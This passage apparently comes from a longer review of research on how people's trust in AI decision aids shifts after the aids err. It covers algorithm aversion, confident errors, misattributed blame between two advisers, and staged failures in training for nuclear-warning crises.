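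Crisis researchers do not seem to have varied an AI's displayed probability yet. In Tao's final nuclear crisis, everyone with an AI saw the same 67%. Horowitz and Kahn, and Kahn and colleagues, described the past testing of their "high confidence" advisers but gave no probability. The closest test is the hostage scenario, in which the chance that the hostages were at the site was 50%, 65% or 80%, and other risks varied too. People generally opposed the operations when the estimates were pessimistic and supported them when they were optimistic, but they had no way in the scenario to check how often analysts who gave an 80% chance turned out to be right.

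## How do people react after the AI has been wrong?

People who use a decision aid for long enough will see it fail. Suppose a radar operator learns that her aid labelled an airliner hostile. She may follow its advice less often. She may become less sure of her own judgements, even those she makes without the aid. Or she may notice that it fails with low-flying aircraft and distrust it only in those cases. Only the last reaction improves her discrimination, because she will then be more confident in the aid's advice when it is probably right than when it is probably wrong.

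People who follow an AI's advice less after it has been wrong avoid some bad advice but also lose some good advice. A researcher who tests them only with bad advice will record an improvement whether they have become better at recognizing bad advice or just follow all advice less.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and forecast how past students had ranked among their classmates. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw the model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles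 of the truth.

The model's forecasts were clearly better, with a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often. Judging by the published test statistics, seeing both sets of results reduced the share of people who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage points, compared with not seeing it perform. The gap was about 15 points in a larger study, in which 1,036 people forecast how US states ranked by airline passengers. Their error was nearly twice the model's.

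Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human. Seeing a human make mistakes did not significantly reduce how many people chose the human.

The participants' beliefs help explain this. The table shows how often people in the first study thought a forecast would fall within five percentiles of the truth, and how often it did.

| | Saw no results | Saw the model's results | Saw both | Actual |
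|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts | 46.5% | 28.2% | 36.7% | 17.8% |
| Own forecasts | 37.0% | 32.7% | 31.6% | 13.8% |

People overestimated the model's accuracy, and seeing its results made their estimates more accurate. But they then made worse choices between the model's forecasts and their own, because they corrected their opinion of the model much more than their opinion of themselves. Those who saw both the model's results and their own still believed the model was more accurate, yet most of them bet on their own forecasts.

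Seeing the model's errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in their own forecasts. On a five-point scale, that confidence averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.60 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the first group and 2.49 in the second.

Participants had to choose either the model or their own judgement for all ten students, so the study can't show whether seeing the errors helped them learn when the model was worth following.

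### When people forgive an error

An officer with a decision aid, by contrast, can accept, adjust or reject each piece of advice, and that freedom may reduce aversion. The follow-up paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

The size of the error also matters. Experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that people stopped avoiding the AI as the error they had heard about became smaller, or as the human forecaster's error became larger. Users may therefore be more likely to keep trusting an aid that mistakes one fighter for another than one that mistakes an airliner for a bomber.

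*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally grew over many tasks as feedback showed people that the AI was accurate. But when following the AI left someone worse off than their own answer would have, their trust dropped on the next task, and this drop was associated with poorer performance afterwards. These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test.

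Trust can also return when it shouldn't. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a robot that helps with bathing lower when it began making mistakes, but their ratings then rose almost to their starting level although the mistakes continued. The researchers could not say why, but they suggest people may have seen these mistakes as fairly minor.

The 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which language models argued for right or wrong answers, partly support the 2015 finding. People relied heavily on the models from the start and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of errors. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed always-right models 67% of the time and always-wrong models 21% of the time.

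Another of these experiments gave language models and human advisers either a perfect record or one with half the answers wrong. Compared with the perfect record, the flawed one reduced reliance on the models more than reliance on the humans. But people still followed the models more often overall, so being less tolerant of a machine's errors doesn't necessarily lead people to prefer a human.

### How many confident mistakes does it take?

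*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how quickly trust falls after an AI is confidently wrong, and how quickly it returns. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence level. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

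The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. After ten normal questions, some participants saw between one and nine wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence. The AI then returned to normal.

| Confident errors | Estimated change in bets | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
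|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear effect on people's bets, but three did. People who saw five were still betting less at least 25 questions later. That is a slow recovery for an experiment that took an average of 6.7 minutes, but such a short experiment provides little evidence about whether an officer would still distrust a system weeks after an error.

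In the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants bet on their own verdict about each AI answer, which could be that the AI was wrong. The bets are therefore closer to a measure of decision confidence than of trust in the AI, which is how the paper interprets them. By the end, people who saw five errors judged 90% of answers correctly. The best possible rule, which accepts every answer with more than 45% confidence and rejects the rest, would get about 91%. Their judgement had recovered almost completely, but they bet about a fifth less than people who had seen no confident errors.

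Some people probably rejected correct answers after seeing the AI make errors, since most groups that saw errors judged the later answers less accurately. But the published accuracy figures combine two kinds of mistake, rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one. Researchers need to count the first kind separately, because an officer who has lost trust in her system would mostly make that kind.

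People also trust an AI less after it gives correct answers with too little confidence. Five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence lowered people's bets, though by less than five confident errors did. People still earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents after neither kind of error.

Distrust also spread from one question topic to another. In a version with both mathematics and trivia questions, confident errors in one topic lowered bets on that topic by 0.94 cents and on the other by 0.53 cents. People partly recognised where the AI had failed, which is a step towards better discrimination, but they also became more cautious about answers that the errors were little evidence about. In the same way, a false missile alarm could make a crew doubt the same system's aircraft identifications, even if different software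 produces them.

### Two advisers and one late result

Errors are harder to learn from when several systems contributed to the decision and the result comes late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) used a naval game to study this. Each player commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the carrier and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's carrier. Players had 30 seconds to decide. The final score appeared only at the end, and the game showed negative scores as zero.

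Neither AI gave the best advice, but the defensive one hurt players' scores more. It favoured sending defenders out immediately and together, but players scored better when they waited and sent them out gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less.

The 26 players in the analysis often made the wrong correction. After a bad game, many who had attacked early kept the same defence and attacked later in the next game. After a good game, they usually kept attacking early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and often the wrong AI.

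The change in play is clearer than the reason for it. Players rated their trust in each AI after every game, but Parakh and Feigh did not analyse those ratings, so they infer blame from how people played. A player who correctly suspected her defence might still have held back attackers to keep aircraft in reserve. Others may have become more cautious after losing. The best strategy is also uncertain, because the researchers identified it from the scores in these games and did not prove it optimal.

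Even so, the problem is likely to arise in a real crisis. Suppose one AI flags a missile launch, another estimates the adversary's intent, and officials raise the alert level in response to a false alarm. If the first AI was at fault but officials blame the second, they will discount the sounder system and keep trusting the one that failed. Their overall trust in AI might fall by a reasonable amount while they get worse at telling reliable systems from unreliable ones.

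### The trouble with an aid that is always right

Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. One explanation is that checking a consistently accurate aid rarely turns up a mistake. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an operator spends a minute checking each recommendation, she will spend more than 16 hours, on average, to catch one mistake. With an aid whose accuracy varies, she catches mistakes more often, which gives her practice at recognising them and a reason to keep checking.

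A steady aid can be better overall even if people miss a larger share of its failures. In an invented example, people miss 80% of the failures of a steady aid that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and 30% of the failures of an aid that is wrong 50 times in 1,000. The steady aid leaves 0.8 undetected failures per 1,000 cases, and the other leaves 15. An air force should choose the steady aid, but its operators will be badly prepared for its rare failure, and in nuclear warning a single undetected failure could be catastrophic.

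In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people had four conversations with a model that was right either every time or half the time, and they learned the correct answer after each one. In a fifth conversation, about the question they had been least sure of, the model argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others, regardless of its record. The table shows how far people's confidence moved towards the model's answer in that fifth conversation. The values for right answers are calculated from the published estimates, assuming those are simple averages.

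| Model's earlier record | Last answer right | Last answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | about 44 points | 46 points |
| Right half the time | about 36 points | 23 points |

After a perfect record, wrong advice moved people as much as right advice did. After a mixed record, wrong advice had only half the effect it had after a perfect record, while the effect of right advice fell by about a fifth. People seem to have trusted the AI less and also become better at telling right advice from wrong. But the pattern in the table could easily be luck, because each value comes from only 16 to 24 people, and across all the experiments the models persuaded people more when arguing for the truth only if those people were already very confident in their position.

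The order of the AI's successes and failures may matter too. Parakh and Feigh cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which participants judged whether people in a kitchen were following its rules. Those who saw a correct AI suggestion first relied on the AI more, and showed more automation bias, than those who saw an incorrect one first.

### Can staged failures teach better judgement?

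If steady success makes people careless, trainers could stage failures in exercises instead of waiting for real ones. The most encouraging result for crisis decisions is that Tao's participants had a launch rate of 9.1% if they had seen the AI fail once, compared with 31.4% if they had seen no failures. In the question game, one confident error barely changed people's bets. The failure in Tao's experiment may have had more effect because it was severe and made up a quarter of the AI's record.

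But the only test Tao describes used a false warning, so we can't tell from the low launch rate whether the same people would have dismissed a true one. Published figures on West Point cadets who rejected correct advice don't help either, because those figures probably include cadets who had agreed with the AI from the start.

The next table uses an invented example to show what is missing. Three groups of officers, two of which have seen staged failures, each judge 100 false warnings and 100 true ones.

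| Officers | False warnings accepted | True warnings accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staged failure | 31 | 80 | 74.5% |
| Staged failure, now check more carefully | 9 | 75 | 83% |
| Staged failure, now mostly ignore the AI | 9 | 20 | 55.5% |

Both trained groups accept 9 false warnings, so their training would look equally successful in a test with only false warnings. But the careful officers have become better at telling true warnings from false ones, while the others have become worse overall because they reject 80 of the 100 true warnings.

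If trainers made attacks as rare in the exercises as they are in reality, overall accuracy wouldn't reliably distinguish the trained groups either. With one true warning in every 100, the careful officers would be right 90.8% of the time, and those who mostly ignore the AI would be right 90.3%. An officer who rejected every warning would be right 99% of the time. Trainers therefore have to report results for true and false warnings separately.

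Even the full table can't be used to measure calibration, because it doesn't include how confident the officers were. If the training left the careful officers 95% confident, perhaps because they now think no AI can fool them, they are overconfident by 12 percentage points despite their better decisions. They could also be underconfident, like the people who kept betting less after their judgement had recovered.

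Tao's training data may already contain a partial answer. The four training crises came in random order. If the AI always failed in the same crisis, about half of the 44 people in that group saw any given other crisis after the failure and the other half before it. If one of those other crises ended in an attack that the AI had rated as likely, Tao could compare the two halves' threat estimates. Much lower estimates after the failure would suggest that people had begun to discount correct warnings. But participants could easily pass this test by keeping their estimates high, because the AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome and the indicators probably looked alarming too. A correct AI warning that the other evidence only weakly supports would be a harder test.

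Tao sensibly suggests exercises with different kinds of failure. If officers see only false alarms on calm days, they may learn to ignore all calm-day alarms, including one before a surprise attack. A better exercise would mix false alarms, missed attacks and correct warnings that look doubtful, and officers would learn afterwards which system failed and why. Otherwise, they might blame the wrong system, as players in the naval game seem to have done.

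### When the answer comes too late

Exercises matter because a real warning may give no feedback before the decision is final. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants learned to discount an always-wrong model only when they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, the bad model persuaded them at least as often as the good one. An officer with a few minutes to judge a launch warning can't get better at telling correct warnings from false ones in that time unless another sensor gives her something to check the warning against, so she has to rely on what she learned earlier.

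Officers' experience on duty may be one-sided. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one that they have seen resolved in service was false. Each false alarm gives them another reason to dismiss the next warning, and none gives them practice at recognising a real attack. Trainers can correct this only by simulating real attacks as well as false alarms. But if half the warnings in an exercise are true, officers may come to expect the same on duty and become much too ready to believe an alarm. Trainers would have to tell them how rare real attacks are and check that they take this into account when judging a warning.
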